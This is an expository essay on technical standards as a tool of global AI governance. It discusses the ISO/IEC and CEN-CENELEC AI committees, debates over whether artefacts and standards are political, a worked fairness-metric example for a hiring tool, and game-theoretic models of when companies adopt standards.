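# Technical standards as a tool of global AI governance

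## What technical standards are and who writes them

A technical standard is a document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, so that people who have never met can do it the same way. For example, one company's scanner can read another company's barcode because a committee settled how the bars encode data. Cashiers, nurses and airline staff scan billions of barcodes every day, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Newsletter No.10* (2026). Other committees have settled the dimensions of shipping containers and the file format in which libraries archive electronic documents. Another committee has been writing international standards for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2018.

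### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. The current edition dates from 2004, and ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists it as confirmed in August 2024. Guide 2 defines a standard as a document that provides "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results" for "common and repeated use", with the aim of achieving "the optimum degree of order in a given context". The document's drafters must reach consensus, which means general agreement rather than unanimity, and a "recognized body" must approve it.

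That last phrase leaves much open. In a note to the definition, reproduced by the Croatian standards body HZN, ISO and IEC add that standards should be based on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience" and promote "optimum community benefits". A committee can learn from science how two test methods differ in accuracy, but it has to decide for itself which community should benefit and how much order is enough.

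The political scientists Büthe and Mattli define "standard" more broadly in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They count as an international standard any rule by which an expert body prescribes the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product, whether the rule binds in law ("de jure") or only in practice ("de facto"). Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that this definition includes the work of business consortia and open-source communities, which have no formal consensus procedure and no government recognition. They keep to the narrow sense because the broad one covers too many kinds of document to analyse together. The narrow sense is better for asking what a standards body can do, but it leaves out some rules that companies follow just as closely.

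Even in the narrow sense, standards have near relatives. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions* puts them in one family with technical specifications, codes of practice and regulations. The differences are easiest to see on a single subject, such as red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses:

- A legislature can pass a law that requires red teaming, and every developer in its jurisdiction must then comply.
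- A developer can promise it in a company policy, and can drop the promise next year without asking anyone.
- A research group can publish a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of attacks with a scoring rule. People can then compare systems, but no system has to reach any particular score.
- An engineering team can write a technical specification for its own testing software. ISO (1976), in an older edition of Guide 2, held that a specification becomes a standard only when it is public, has the general approval of the interests it affects, and has the approval of a recognised body.
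- ISO and IEC can write a standard-setting document on red teaming, and they have started: ISO lists one in development, as part 7 of a series on testing AI. National delegations have to agree on the text. Once it is out, nobody has to follow it unless a law, a contract or a customer demands it.

All these documents could have nearly the same wording, but they differ in who had to agree to the text beforehand and who can change it afterwards. In practice, though, Roberts and Ziosi note that guidance from the Frontier Model Forum (an industry group of AI developers), benchmarks from the engineering consortium MLCommons and reports from government AI safety institutes often work much as formal standards do.

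### Products and processes

A product standard covers the dimensions, performance, testing and labelling of what an organisation makes, while a process standard covers how the organisation works. The barcode standards are product standards. ISO 9001 is a process standard that describes how a firm should manage quality, whatever it sells. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) credits ISO 9001 with making contracts across borders easier, because a buyer can expect suppliers in different countries to manage quality consistently.

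AI has both product and process standards. ISO and IEC have a product standard for assessing machine learning classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". A revision, numbered ISO/IEC 4213, will extend it to other tasks, such as recommendation. The main process standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews an organisation uses to oversee the AI it builds or uses. The standard is meant to encourage "responsible development and use" of AI, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025). Its drafters followed the approach of ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for information security.

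The distinction matters because AI changes quickly. A management standard still applies when a developer moves from classifiers to chatbots, but a test for classifiers is then of little use. Cihon adds that a process standard need not impose a new cost with each version of a product. But a process standard doesn't directly test the product that might do harm, so two companies can both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and release systems of very different quality.

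### The organisations

ISO, founded in 1947 and based in Geneva, is independent of governments. It has more than 170 member countries, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Each country takes part through a national standards body, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in the United States or BSI in the United Kingdom. The IEC does similar work for electrical and electronic technology, and its members are national committees. Both are private institutions in which national delegations have equal votes, as Fort explains in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Both earn money by selling their standards, so most of the texts are behind a paywall.

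The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are states. Roberts and Ziosi group it with ISO and the IEC as the "Big Three", the principal standards bodies that the World Trade Organization formally recognises. The ITU's AI standards mostly cover the use of AI in telecommunications networks. According to ISS, ITU deputy secretary-general Tomas Lamanauskas said at a 2025 summit on AI standards that the ITU had published about 70 AI-related standards and had more than 200 in development.

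The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional organisation whose Standards Association produced the standards for Ethernet and Wi-Fi. The association has since worked on the ethics of autonomous systems and bias in algorithms. Fort does not regard the IEEE as truly international, because a disproportionate share of its participants come from the United States.

Europe has its own pair of bodies, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC). They work together so closely that people usually write their names as one, CEN-CENELEC. According to slides from an event for their committee officers (CEN and CENELEC, 2026), there are 34 members, and national standards bodies cast the votes.

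The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency. In 2023 it published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and in 2024 it published a plan for US engagement in international AI standards. According to Fort, the plan lists shared testing practices and incident response among the topics ready for standardisation, and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, among those that need more science first. The framework is one government's guidance, so it fits Büthe and Mattli's definition better than the one in Guide 2.

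### The two AI committees

ISO and the IEC set up Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1) in 1987 to pool their work on information technology. Its subcommittee 42 (SC 42), which first met in Beijing in April 2018, writes the international AI standards. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the subcommittee's programme covers terminology, data, trustworthiness, testing, governance and "ethical and societal concerns". SC 42 also advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields, such as health informatics and financial services. ANSI runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, chairs it. In 2024 its working group leaders came from countries including Canada, China, Ireland and Japan.

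According to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee had 49 participating national bodies and 26 observers in September 2025, with more than 800 experts across its groups. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, counts 44 published SC 42 standards as of July 2026, with another 48 in development. The subcommittee has grown fast since December 2020, when ISO listed 6 published standards, 31 participating members and 16 observers.

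The 44 "standards" include technical reports, which give information but set no requirements. Many of the national bodies on the list do not attend meetings. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the hosts of the April 2026 plenary in Singapore announced "more than 35 national bodies", about half of the membership, and over 250 experts. ISO also lists formal ties, which it calls liaisons, between SC 42 and organisations that are not national bodies, including the European Commission, the OECD, IEEE, the ITU, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI.

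The European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC. In July 2026 it had 18 published documents and 35 in development, again by Portail Qualité's count. JTC 21 considers international standards, including those of SC 42, for adoption in Europe, and writes its own where it wants something different. Its scope also requires it, unlike SC 42, to "underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values". The most important of these laws is the EU AI Act, for which JTC 21 is drafting harmonised standards, meaning standards that the European Commission requests to support a law.

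### Standards as global governance

Global governance means making and upholding rules across borders without a world government. States do some of this through treaties, but companies, professional bodies and other organisations do it too. Cihon counts international coordination, collaboration across borders and the regimes of global trade as forms of global governance.

Private organisations already write many standards. Büthe and Mattli studied ISO, the IEC and the International Accounting Standards Board, whose financial reporting rules corporations use in more than a hundred countries. Governments have given such bodies extensive authority to regulate, partly because common rules help global markets and partly because public regulators often lack the expertise and resources for complex technical tasks. The people who write rules in these organisations can therefore affect people in countries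 whose legislatures never voted on those rules.

People disagree about how much room this leaves for deliberate policy. On one view, standards respond to market need. When companies' parts do not fit together, or customers cannot compare their products, the companies send engineers to a committee to solve the problem. Fort describes ISO and the IEC in roughly this way, saying that they set no agenda of their own and "react to the market need", which their members express by approving proposals for new work. If market need fully explains which standards get written, a missing standard usually means that nobody wanted one enough to write it.

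On the other view, standards are a policy instrument that people can use deliberately to get results the market would not have produced. Peter Cihon made this case to the AI safety community, the researchers and organisations who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, in his 2019 report for the Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He called standards "a tool for global governance", but said they depend on "institutional entrepreneurs", people who actively use standards to promote good outcomes. He observed that ISO's work on AI at the time aimed mainly at market efficiency and IEEE's at ethical concerns. The leading AI research organisations that shared his worries about larger risks were "conspicuously absent", and he urged them to join in. Five years later, Fort quoted the same diagnosis and still thought the existing work might not be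 enough.

The committees' remits combine the two views. SC 42 resolved at its first meeting to include societal concerns in its programme, and JTC 21's scope lists "European market and societal needs" alongside EU legislation. A defender of the market view can still doubt that a committee will get far on subjects where no company gains from a standard. Safety practice in basic AI research is one such subject, because a laboratory's customers do not buy its research process and have little reason to ask about it. Cihon agreed that a standard for it was unlikely to appear "without concerted effort from the AI community", and he took that as a reason to make the effort.

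## The argument that technologies and standards are political

If people can use standards as policy tools, a document that looks purely technical can settle a political question. Scholars of technology made a similar argument about "artefacts", meaning machines and buildings, decades before anyone wrote an AI standard. In the best-known version, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) argued that people can judge a machine by the power it gives some of them over others, as well as by how efficiently it works. By "politics" he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, which covers much more than governments and elections.

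### Winner's two claims

Winner argued that the design of a technology can settle a dispute within a community. His example was the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited mainly large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, although the harvest had grown, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. The researchers wanted to make harvesting cheaper, and Winner did not think anyone had plotted this outcome, but their design favoured large growers over small growers and farm workers.

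Winner also claims that some technologies require certain relations of power, or at least fit best with them. The atom bomb is the clearest case, because any state that keeps one needs a strict chain of command to control it. Nuclear power is a less clear case. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges, Winner's best-known critic, reads him in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999) as saying that people cannot choose nuclear plants and also keep democratic forms of society. France and Sweden have done both for decades, so the claim is too strong in that form. The view that a nuclear plant needs hierarchy and guards on its own site is easier to defend.

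Both claims have counterparts in standards, which can settle disputes and can suit one kind of organisation better than another. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, assumes an organisation has managers, written policies and regular reviews. A large company already has these, but a loose group of open-source volunteers usually doesn't.

### The low bridges of Long Island

Winner's most famous example is a set of about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, east of New York City. Robert Moses, who directed much of the region's public building from the 1920s onwards, laid out parkways there and created a large public beach, Jones Beach. According to Winner, Moses had the overpasses built too low for buses to keep out poor and Black New Yorkers who had no cars. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker* (1974). If the story is true,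 one official's prejudice affected who could reach the beach for as long as the overpasses stood.

Joerges traced the story to two conversations Caro had about half a century after the event. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, told Caro that Moses had ordered low bridges to keep buses out. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled stopping his car, buying a yardstick and measuring a clearance of eleven feet at the curb, which could show that the bridge was low but not why it was built that way.

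Joerges then offered a more ordinary explanation for the low bridges. Parkways throughout the United States were closed to buses and trucks, and the only exception he knew of was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers told him that raising the bridges would have cost a lot and helped nobody, since buses could not legally drive under them. People could also reach Long Island's beaches by railway and ordinary roads. Joerges called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel", but he doubted that the bridges had done what Winner said they did.

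Later measurements support Caro. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, also had doubts about the story, as he explains in Bunk's *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. In 2017 he compared the 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period. The eastbound clearances on the Southern State averaged 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, according to NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges*. Newsday's *Biden plan engenders debate over infrastructure and racism* reports that clearances there were usually at least a foot lower than elsewhere. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth.

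Other historians were not persuaded. Outside the Beltway's *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked* quotes a 2021 *Washington Post* fact check, for which the historian Peter Shulman examined the same figures. He noted that a modern bus is about 118 inches tall and that the highest clearance in Campanella's comparison was about 123 inches, which leaves too little room for safety. If buses could not safely use the other parkways either, an extra foot of height would have made no difference. Shulman admitted that he did not know how tall buses were in the 1920s. Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York, attributed the low bridges to cost. The *Post* left the matter open, which seems right because the bridges were unusually low but the evidence for the motive is one man's memory.

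Some of Winner's critics thought it a mistake to look for a verdict at all. Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, called the tale "a form of urban legend" and doubted that anyone could establish Moses's true intentions. In their view a technology "does and does not have politics", and scholars should study the competing accounts without trying to pick a correct one. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied that he had never offered a final version of the story, and that people who have to deal with a real bridge or road need an account definite enough to act on, which they negotiate with the politicians, experts and users involved. A standards committee is in the same position, because its members can disagree for years about what "bias" means but must eventually publish one text.

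The story has also changed as people have retold it, which was one of Joerges's complaints. Winner himself changed it in *The whale and the reactor* (Winner, 2020), where he placed the bridges on the Long Island Expressway instead of the parkways and credited the account of Moses's motive to Koppelman instead of Shapiro.

### What is left without the bridges

Winner's general argument does not depend on the Moses example. The tomato harvester had large political effects although its designers intended none. Winner made the same point about buildings that people in wheelchairs cannot enter, which he blamed mostly on long neglect. The French sociologist Bruno Latour went further and doubted that intentions matter much. In Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022), he gives the example of Parisian apartment blocks whose architects added back stairs to keep servants away from their employers. Students ended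 up using the stairs, which the architects had not planned for.

Joerges's criticism does apply to this broader argument. He thought one could show that almost any building's form had failed to control people as intended. In his view, the power lies in "authorization", meaning the rules about who may use a thing. On Long Island, then, a rule kept bus passengers off the parkways, and park authorities across the country applied much the same rule.

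A shared rule for a whole class of roads is close to being a standard, and this one favoured people with cars, whatever its drafters thought about race. Joerges's objection therefore strengthens the case that standards are political, even though it weakens the case that bridges are. One of his correspondents pointed out that working-class families could buy cheap cars by the 1920s, so the rule excluded fewer people than it might seem.

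### How a standard distributes costs and benefits

Writing a standard for wheelchair ramps requires at least three choices. The first is how to define the ramp's users, who might push their own chairs, have a helper or use a motor. The second is what to measure, such as the slope. The third is the threshold, which US accessibility standards generally set at a maximum slope of one in twelve, so a ramp that rises one foot must be at least twelve feet long.

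Technical knowledge narrows these choices but doesn't settle them. An engineer can work out how much force it takes to climb each slope, and a survey can show how many wheelchair users have the strength. A limit of one in twenty would let more people in without help, but the same ramp would then be twenty feet long, and a small shop might not have room for it. Measurements can't determine how many people it is acceptable to exclude so that shops can save eight feet of pavement. Whoever sets the limit makes that political decision, whether or not they think of it as one.

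Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star made a similar argument about categories in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a study of classification systems ranging from the international list of diseases to the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. They argued that every standard and category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. That is plainly true of apartheid's categories but much less true of many engineering standards. The exact width of the stripes in a barcode matters little once all scanners can read them, though firms may still bargain hard over whose design the others adopt. A standard is more political the more the available options differ for the people they affect.

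In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge give automated discrimination and system safety as examples of ideas that become political once someone has to define them in measurable terms. Citing earlier research, they add that lawmakers may like to pass sensitive questions to standards bodies because those bodies get less public attention. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (2026), Abdu and Jacobs criticize the metrics that companies use to test AI on similar grounds, because these metrics sound objective but stand for poorly specified social ideas.

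### One hiring tool and several verdicts

Fairness in hiring is an example of the problem. Suppose that 200 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for jobs, and an AI tool picks 100 people (50%) from group A and 76 (38%) from group B.

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule as a test for such cases. An investigator divides the lower hiring rate by the higher one, and a result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that the process harms the group with the lower rate. Here 38 divided by 50 is 0.76, so the tool fails, but it would have passed if the agencies had set the threshold at 0.75.

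Now suppose the employer also knows who was qualified: 100 of the applicants from group A and 60 of those from group B. The tool picked 80 of the 100 qualified people in group A and 48 of the 60 in group B, which is 80% in both cases. It also picked 20% of the unqualified people in each group, 20 out of 100 in group A and 28 out of 140 in group B. The same decisions then look quite different depending on the measure:

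| What the measure compares | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants hired (four-fifths rule) | 50% | 38% | Fails, ratio 0.76 |
| Share of qualified applicants hired (equality of opportunity) | 80% | 80% | Equal |
| Share of unqualified applicants hired (predictive equality) | 20% | 20% | Equal |
| Share of all decisions that were correct (accuracy) | 80% | 80% | Equal |
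| Share of those hired who were qualified (precision) | 80% | 63% | Unequal |

A better tool would remove the conflict only if it changed what the employer was willing to equalise. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, this tool hires 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p* of the group. It hires 50% of the group when *p* is 0.5 and 38% when *p* is 0.3. Whenever groups differ in *p*, a tool that hires qualified people at the same rate in every group, and does the same for unqualified people, will hire the groups at different overall rates unless it is no better than chance at telling qualified people from unqualified ones.

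The changes the employer needs to make also depend on the measure. To meet the four-fifths rule, the employer could hire four more people from group B or five fewer from group A. Hiring fewer from group A would lower that group's rate to 47.5% and raise the ratio to exactly 0.8 without helping anyone in group B. An employer who aims for equality of opportunity has nothing to change, so that measure also doesn't help the 12 qualified people in group B whom the tool rejected.

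Much depends on who counts as qualified. Suppose the employer based its definition on old performance reviews, in which biased managers had marked down 30 capable people in group B. If the tool hired these people at the same 20% rate as others classed as unqualified, it hired 6 of them. It therefore hired 54 of the 90 people in group B who could do the job, or 60%, compared with 80% in group A. The same decisions that passed the test under the employer's definition fail it when these 30 people are counted as qualified.

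In 2021 SC 42, the international AI committee, published ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making*, which describes ways to measure and treat bias from data collection through to use. Its chapter on assessment starts with the confusion matrix, a count of a system's right and wrong decisions. It then covers equalized odds (which requires the second and third rows of the table above to match), equality of opportunity, demographic parity and predictive equality. All but demographic parity compare how often the system is right or wrong about each group, so they treat bias as a matter of accuracy. The hiring tool passes these three measures but fails demographic parity, which compares only the shares hired.

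TR 24027 is only a technical report, so nobody has to use any of these measures. It also separates wanted from unwanted bias. In a passage quoted by the law firm Michalsons, unwanted bias is bias "not intended in the objectives" of the system. An employer who only wants to find qualified people could see no unwanted bias in the table, while one who also wants a mixed workforce would see some. This approach leaves much of the political choice to whoever sets the system's objectives, and applicants usually have no say in those, though it may be the most that an international committee can agree on.

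### Whether political standards can keep their authority

In *Can AI Standards Have Politics?* (2024), legal scholar Alicia Solow-Niederman uses examples from the European Union, China and the United States to argue that standards are neither objective nor neutral, which she calls an "inconvenient truth". Policymakers like AI standards because they seem to offer one best method that anybody can apply anywhere. She warns that a standard may lose the authority that made it useful if people come to see it as the product of particular interests and institutions.

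A standard can be political without being arbitrary. It is political if the people who wrote it chose among defensible options that treat people differently, and arbitrary if they had no good reason for their choice. Which side of the road to drive on is arbitrary but hardly political, since either side works equally well as long as everyone uses the same one. The four-fifths rule is political, but only its exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, because there are good reasons to look at hiring rates but none to choose 0.8 over 0.78.

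A standard is captured if one interest controlled the process and bent the result to suit itself. It would be capture, for example, if AI vendors got a committee to drop every fairness measure that their products failed. If vendors, employers and applicants' groups argued openly and settled on equality of opportunity, the result would be just as political but not captured. Mueller and Yoo (2025), who favour AI standards, accept that industry capture is a danger but think careful institutional design and government support can manage it. Even if they are too optimistic, capture is still something to check for in each case, by looking at who took part and which options they rejected.

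People have good reason to distrust a captured standard and some reason to distrust an arbitrary one, but it is less clear that they should abandon a standard merely because somebody had to make a choice in setting it. For example, the agencies behind the four-fifths rule described it as a rule of thumb, and employers went on using it for decades because it let them work out when an investigator was likely to take an interest. Similarly, a shipping firm would keep using standard containers even if it learned how bitterly the committee had argued about their size, because ports everywhere are equipped to handle them.

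Both examples are backed by more than respect for experts, either by a regulator or by the practical need to fit in with everyone else. Solow-Niederman's worry is stronger for a voluntary standard on a disputed value, which has neither kind of backing. A company in another country, with different laws and a different history of discrimination, might reasonably ask why it should adopt an American ratio. The committee could no longer answer that science had shown the ratio to be best. It would have to explain its reasons, and the company might not share them. So her argument counts against the hope for one formula that works everywhere, at least on subjects like fairness.

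A standard can also get authority from how it was made. Showing that a standard involves value choices undermines the idea that it is purely technical, but the consensus behind it may still be real. Abdu and Jacobs worry that AI companies describe their own tests in the language of standards, and so borrow this authority without reaching agreement with anyone outside the company.

The European Commission has recently put some of this authority at risk by intervening openly. Hennessy and Mügge report that Commission officials were unusually involved in working group discussions on AI standards, especially on fundamental rights. The Commission had a good reason, since private committees were deciding questions that elected lawmakers had left open. But Hennessy and Mügge warn that such steps could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole. They base this warning on documents,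 observation and interviews with people close to the process, but do not show that companies have begun to trust the standards less.

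## When markets produce standards and when they do not

Someone can accept that standards settle political questions and still want companies to write them, because governments often know less about the technology and have interests of their own. But this argument only works if companies would voluntarily write and follow the standards that other people need. They have good reasons to do so in some cases and good reasons not to in others.

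### The case for leaving standards to companies

The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) sets out the market-led position. The chamber, which represents more than 45 million companies, wants standards committees to work on "identified market needs" and to have "strong business support". Companies often build AI systems from parts made by companies in other countries, and they know what engineers can implement. If every government wrote its own technical requirements, a developer with customers in ten countries might have to meet ten versions of the same rule. The chamber lists "policy-driven standard setting" among the causes of overlapping standards, because some participants use committee projects to pursue public policy or trade goals.

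In *Small Yards, Big Tents* (2024), Cameron Kerry, a former acting US Secretary of Commerce, judges a standard mainly by whether people adopt it. A company can ignore a voluntary standard that it finds useless, but it has to obey a bad regulation until the law changes. Kerry thinks standards bodies are generally better informed and more agile than governments, and that their procedures weed out weak proposals. He reports that, according to participants, Chinese attempts to game the process have mostly failed. The participants have some interest in believing that their own procedures work, but they also saw the process firsthand.

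Kerry worries more that governments will damage a working system. About 80% of European standards start as industry proposals and about 20% as requests from the European Commission. He warns that the Commission could use new powers to impose its own specifications, and that the US government could claim the lead on any subject it connects with national security. If governments respond to each other in kind, they could start a "standardization arms race". Companies would also have less reason to send good engineers to a committee if a government could override its decisions.

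Many useful standards needed no government plan. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) cites Microsoft Windows and the Blu-ray disc as specifications that became standards by winning in the market. It also credits the standard freight container with a major part in lowering long-distance shipping costs.

Other examples are hard to reconcile with the market view. When fire swept through Baltimore in the early 1900s, crews came from as far away as New York but mostly had to stand by, because couplings were standardized only locally and their hoses didn't fit the city's hydrants. Mobile phone makers changed battery shapes and connectors with every model, which forced customers to buy replacements from the same brand. In 1986 Japan's young ski industry persuaded a consumer safety association to adopt a design standard that no foreign manufacturer met, on the grounds that Japanese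 snow was different. The phone and ski makers got what they wanted, so business support for an arrangement is not a reliable sign that it serves anyone else.

Both defenders of the market-led system also ask governments for help. The International Chamber of Commerce wants public funding and tax incentives for companies that take part in committees. Kerry wants the United States to make clear that this work qualifies for research tax credits, since companies are unwilling to spare scientists and engineers for it. The requests make sense, because a company can use a finished standard whether or not it helped write it. But they suggest that even a standard the whole industry wants may come late without public support.

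### Four problems that standards address

Whether companies follow a standard on their own depends largely on what they lose by ignoring it. *International "Standards" and International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) builds a theory on this point, using two kinds of externality. A network externality arises when each user of something gains from others using it too, as with telephones. A traditional externality, the kind the economist Arthur Pigou made famous, arises when an activity harms people who have no say in it, as when a factory pollutes a river. Interoperability standards address the first kind by letting products or organisations work together, while externality standards address the second by limiting harm to outsiders.

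Abbott and Snidal also distinguish effects that come from physical things and technology from effects that come from public policy. The two distinctions together give four problems:

- Technical connection is the problem of making things fit. Fire hoses and hydrants are an example, and so are two AI systems that need to exchange data.
- Transactions across borders become expensive when countries have different rules. For example, US and European regulators use different crash-test dummies, as Büthe and Mattli point out, so a car maker has to run at least two sets of tests.
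- Physical externalities include pollution. An AI model that helps criminals break into strangers' computers would create a similar problem.
- Policy externalities arise when one country's rules hurt another. Cihon feared that governments would keep AI rules lax to attract developers, and that others would weaken theirs to keep up.

Abbott and Snidal expect the mix of private and public governance to depend on what companies and governments each want and can do well, and the level (national, regional or global) to depend on how far the problem spreads. The market account fits technical connection best, because companies understand the problem and lose sales if they don't solve it. It fits policy externalities worst, because governments make the rules that cause them.

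### A game in which both sides want to agree

Suppose two trading blocs, A and B, each have their own method for testing whether an AI system resists attacks. If both use the same method, developers can test once and sell in both blocs. Each bloc would rather use its own method, because its laboratories already know how to run it. In the table below, the first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's.

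| | B uses A's method | B uses B's method |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's method | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's method | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this a coordination game. Once both blocs use A's method, neither wants to leave. B prefers the other method, but switching alone would reduce its gain from 1 to 0. The agreement therefore needs no inspectors or fines, which is why the market view works well for standards like this one.

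Reaching agreement is harder. Suppose the blocs choose without talking, and each sometimes insists on its own method and sometimes gives way. If B insists with probability *q*, A can expect 3(1 − *q*) from insisting and *q* from giving way. These are equal when *q* is ¾, and the same holds for B. When both insist three quarters of the time, they choose the same method in only three cases out of eight. Each then gains 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it could have had by accepting the other's method. A committee can help a great deal just by letting the blocs talk before they commit.

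Talking does not settle whose method they should use. The outcomes (3, 1) and (1, 3) both lie on what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain more unless somebody else gains less. In 1991 the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Global Communications and National Power* that most disputes over international communications were of this kind. Other scholars had concentrated on how better information and well-designed institutions could help states escape outcomes that were bad for everyone, such as (0, 0). Krasner thought this missed the main conflict, which was over which outcome on the frontier to choose, and that relative power mostly decided it.

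Power could do this if we change the game so that A's home market is large enough for A to gain 2 from its own method even when B refuses to use it. A then does better with its own method whatever B does, since it gets 3 instead of 0 if B joins and 2 instead of 1 if B does not. B can only choose between joining for a gain of 1 and staying out for 0, so it joins. Both blocs gain from the agreement and A has not threatened anyone, but A gets exactly the result it wanted.

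Krasner's own cases were radio, telecommunications and remote sensing (observing the Earth from a distance, for instance by satellite). Where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as in radio broadcasting and remote sensing, they reached no general agreement and the stronger states did as they pleased. Where power was more even, states agreed on rules. Before the 1970s, states mainly wanted to avoid an outcome that was bad for all of them, and dividing up the radio spectrum caused little conflict. New technologies then changed states' interests and bargaining power, and they began to fight over their shares of it.

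National power doesn't explain everything, though. In 2001 and 2002 Büthe and Mattli asked standards experts at manufacturing firms in the United States and four European countries whether standards should be developed "first and foremost at the international level". Agreement was 93% among the European firms and 52% among the American ones. American firms also reported more often that the first drafts of ISO and IEC standards differed from what they already did. The United States and Europe were about equally powerful, so national power alone would not explain these differences. Büthe and Mattli attribute them to how each side organises its standards work at home. Their survey does not refute Krasner, because he studied bargaining between governments and they studied private committees, but it suggests that the size of a bloc's economy is a poor guide to who wins in a committee.

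Büthe and Mattli also mention the sociologists Loya and Boli, who saw international standard-setting as a scientific search for the best solution. In the game, this would mean that both blocs gain equally from either method, or that one method is clearly better for both. Some technical questions are like that, but if most were, it would be hard to explain why the share of firms that disagreed with the survey's statement differed so much (48% versus 7%).

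Sometimes the blocs never agree. Electrical plugs still differ between countries with the same voltage, although a common plug would help trade and in some places improve safety. Switching to one would take hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in every building. In the game, a bloc does better to keep its own method if it would lose more than 1 by giving it up.

Combining the blocs' methods may not work either. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen 2009) argues that national standards often differ so much in design that no blend of them works well. States may then use threats to force their own standard on others, or settle for a watered-down compromise that works badly for everyone. One remedy is a side payment. If both blocs use A's method and A pays B 1, for example by funding B's new laboratories, each ends up with 2. B could also accept A's method in return for a concession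 on another subject.

Another remedy is to agree early, before national rules become hard to change. Urpelainen studied efforts by the United States and European countries to align their chemical testing rules through the OECD. They agreed to accept each other's test data but failed to do the same for the notices that companies must file before making or selling a chemical. Urpelainen attributes the difference to how entrenched incompatible national rules already were. This is a problem for the advice to wait for market need, because companies may not feel much need for a common AI test until two blocs have written different ones into their rules, and by then neither bloc may be willing to change.

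### A game in which nobody adopts

Suppose two AI developers are considering a safety practice, such as several weeks of extra testing before each release. Adopting it costs a developer 3 units. It also makes a serious accident less likely, and because an accident would damage trust in both companies, each adoption is worth 2 units to each company.

| | Developer 2 adopts | Developer 2 does not adopt |
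|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 adopts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Developer 1 does not adopt | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If both adopt, each gets 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one does, it gets 2 − 3 = −1 while the other gets 2. Adopting the practice leaves a developer 1 worse off than not adopting it, whatever the other company does. So neither adopts and both get 0, although both would prefer to get 1 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the structure that Abbott and Snidal see in traditional externalities. A committee could write an excellent standard for the practice, and both companies could vote for it, without changing these payoffs.

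A reward that only adopters receive, such as a contract with a customer who insists on the practice, can change these payoffs. If the reward is worth *r*, a developer whose rival has adopted gets 1 + *r* by adopting and 2 by not adopting. A developer whose rival has not adopted gets −1 + *r* by adopting and 0 by not adopting. Adopting is better in both cases once *r* is greater than 1. The reward can be much smaller than the full cost of 3 because the developer already gets 2 back from its own safer testing.

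The reward works only if non-adopters cannot get it. If the customer paid every developer the same *r*, adopting would still leave a company 1 worse off. Economists call a benefit reserved for members a club good, and IILJ's *Typologies for Global Regulation & Governance* notes that such arrangements need someone to police defection. Here, someone has to check that the testing happened, or a company could skip it and still claim the reward.

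The reward needed depends on who would suffer from an accident. If most of the harm fell on the public, a developer might get back only 0.5 from its own safety work instead of 2, and the reward would have to exceed 2.5. This is the more worrying case for AI, because a company may bear only a small part of the damage its product does to strangers.

A defender of the market view could reply that real companies play this game repeatedly. If it repeats every year, each developer can promise to keep testing only as long as its rival does. Cheating then brings 2 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while cooperation brings 1 every year. Cooperation pays if each company values a gain next year at least half as much as the same gain this year. But the threat to stop testing only works if companies can see what their rivals do, and tests inside a laboratory are harder to observe than the price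 of a product. With ten developers instead of two, the agreement may also be hard to maintain after one leaves.

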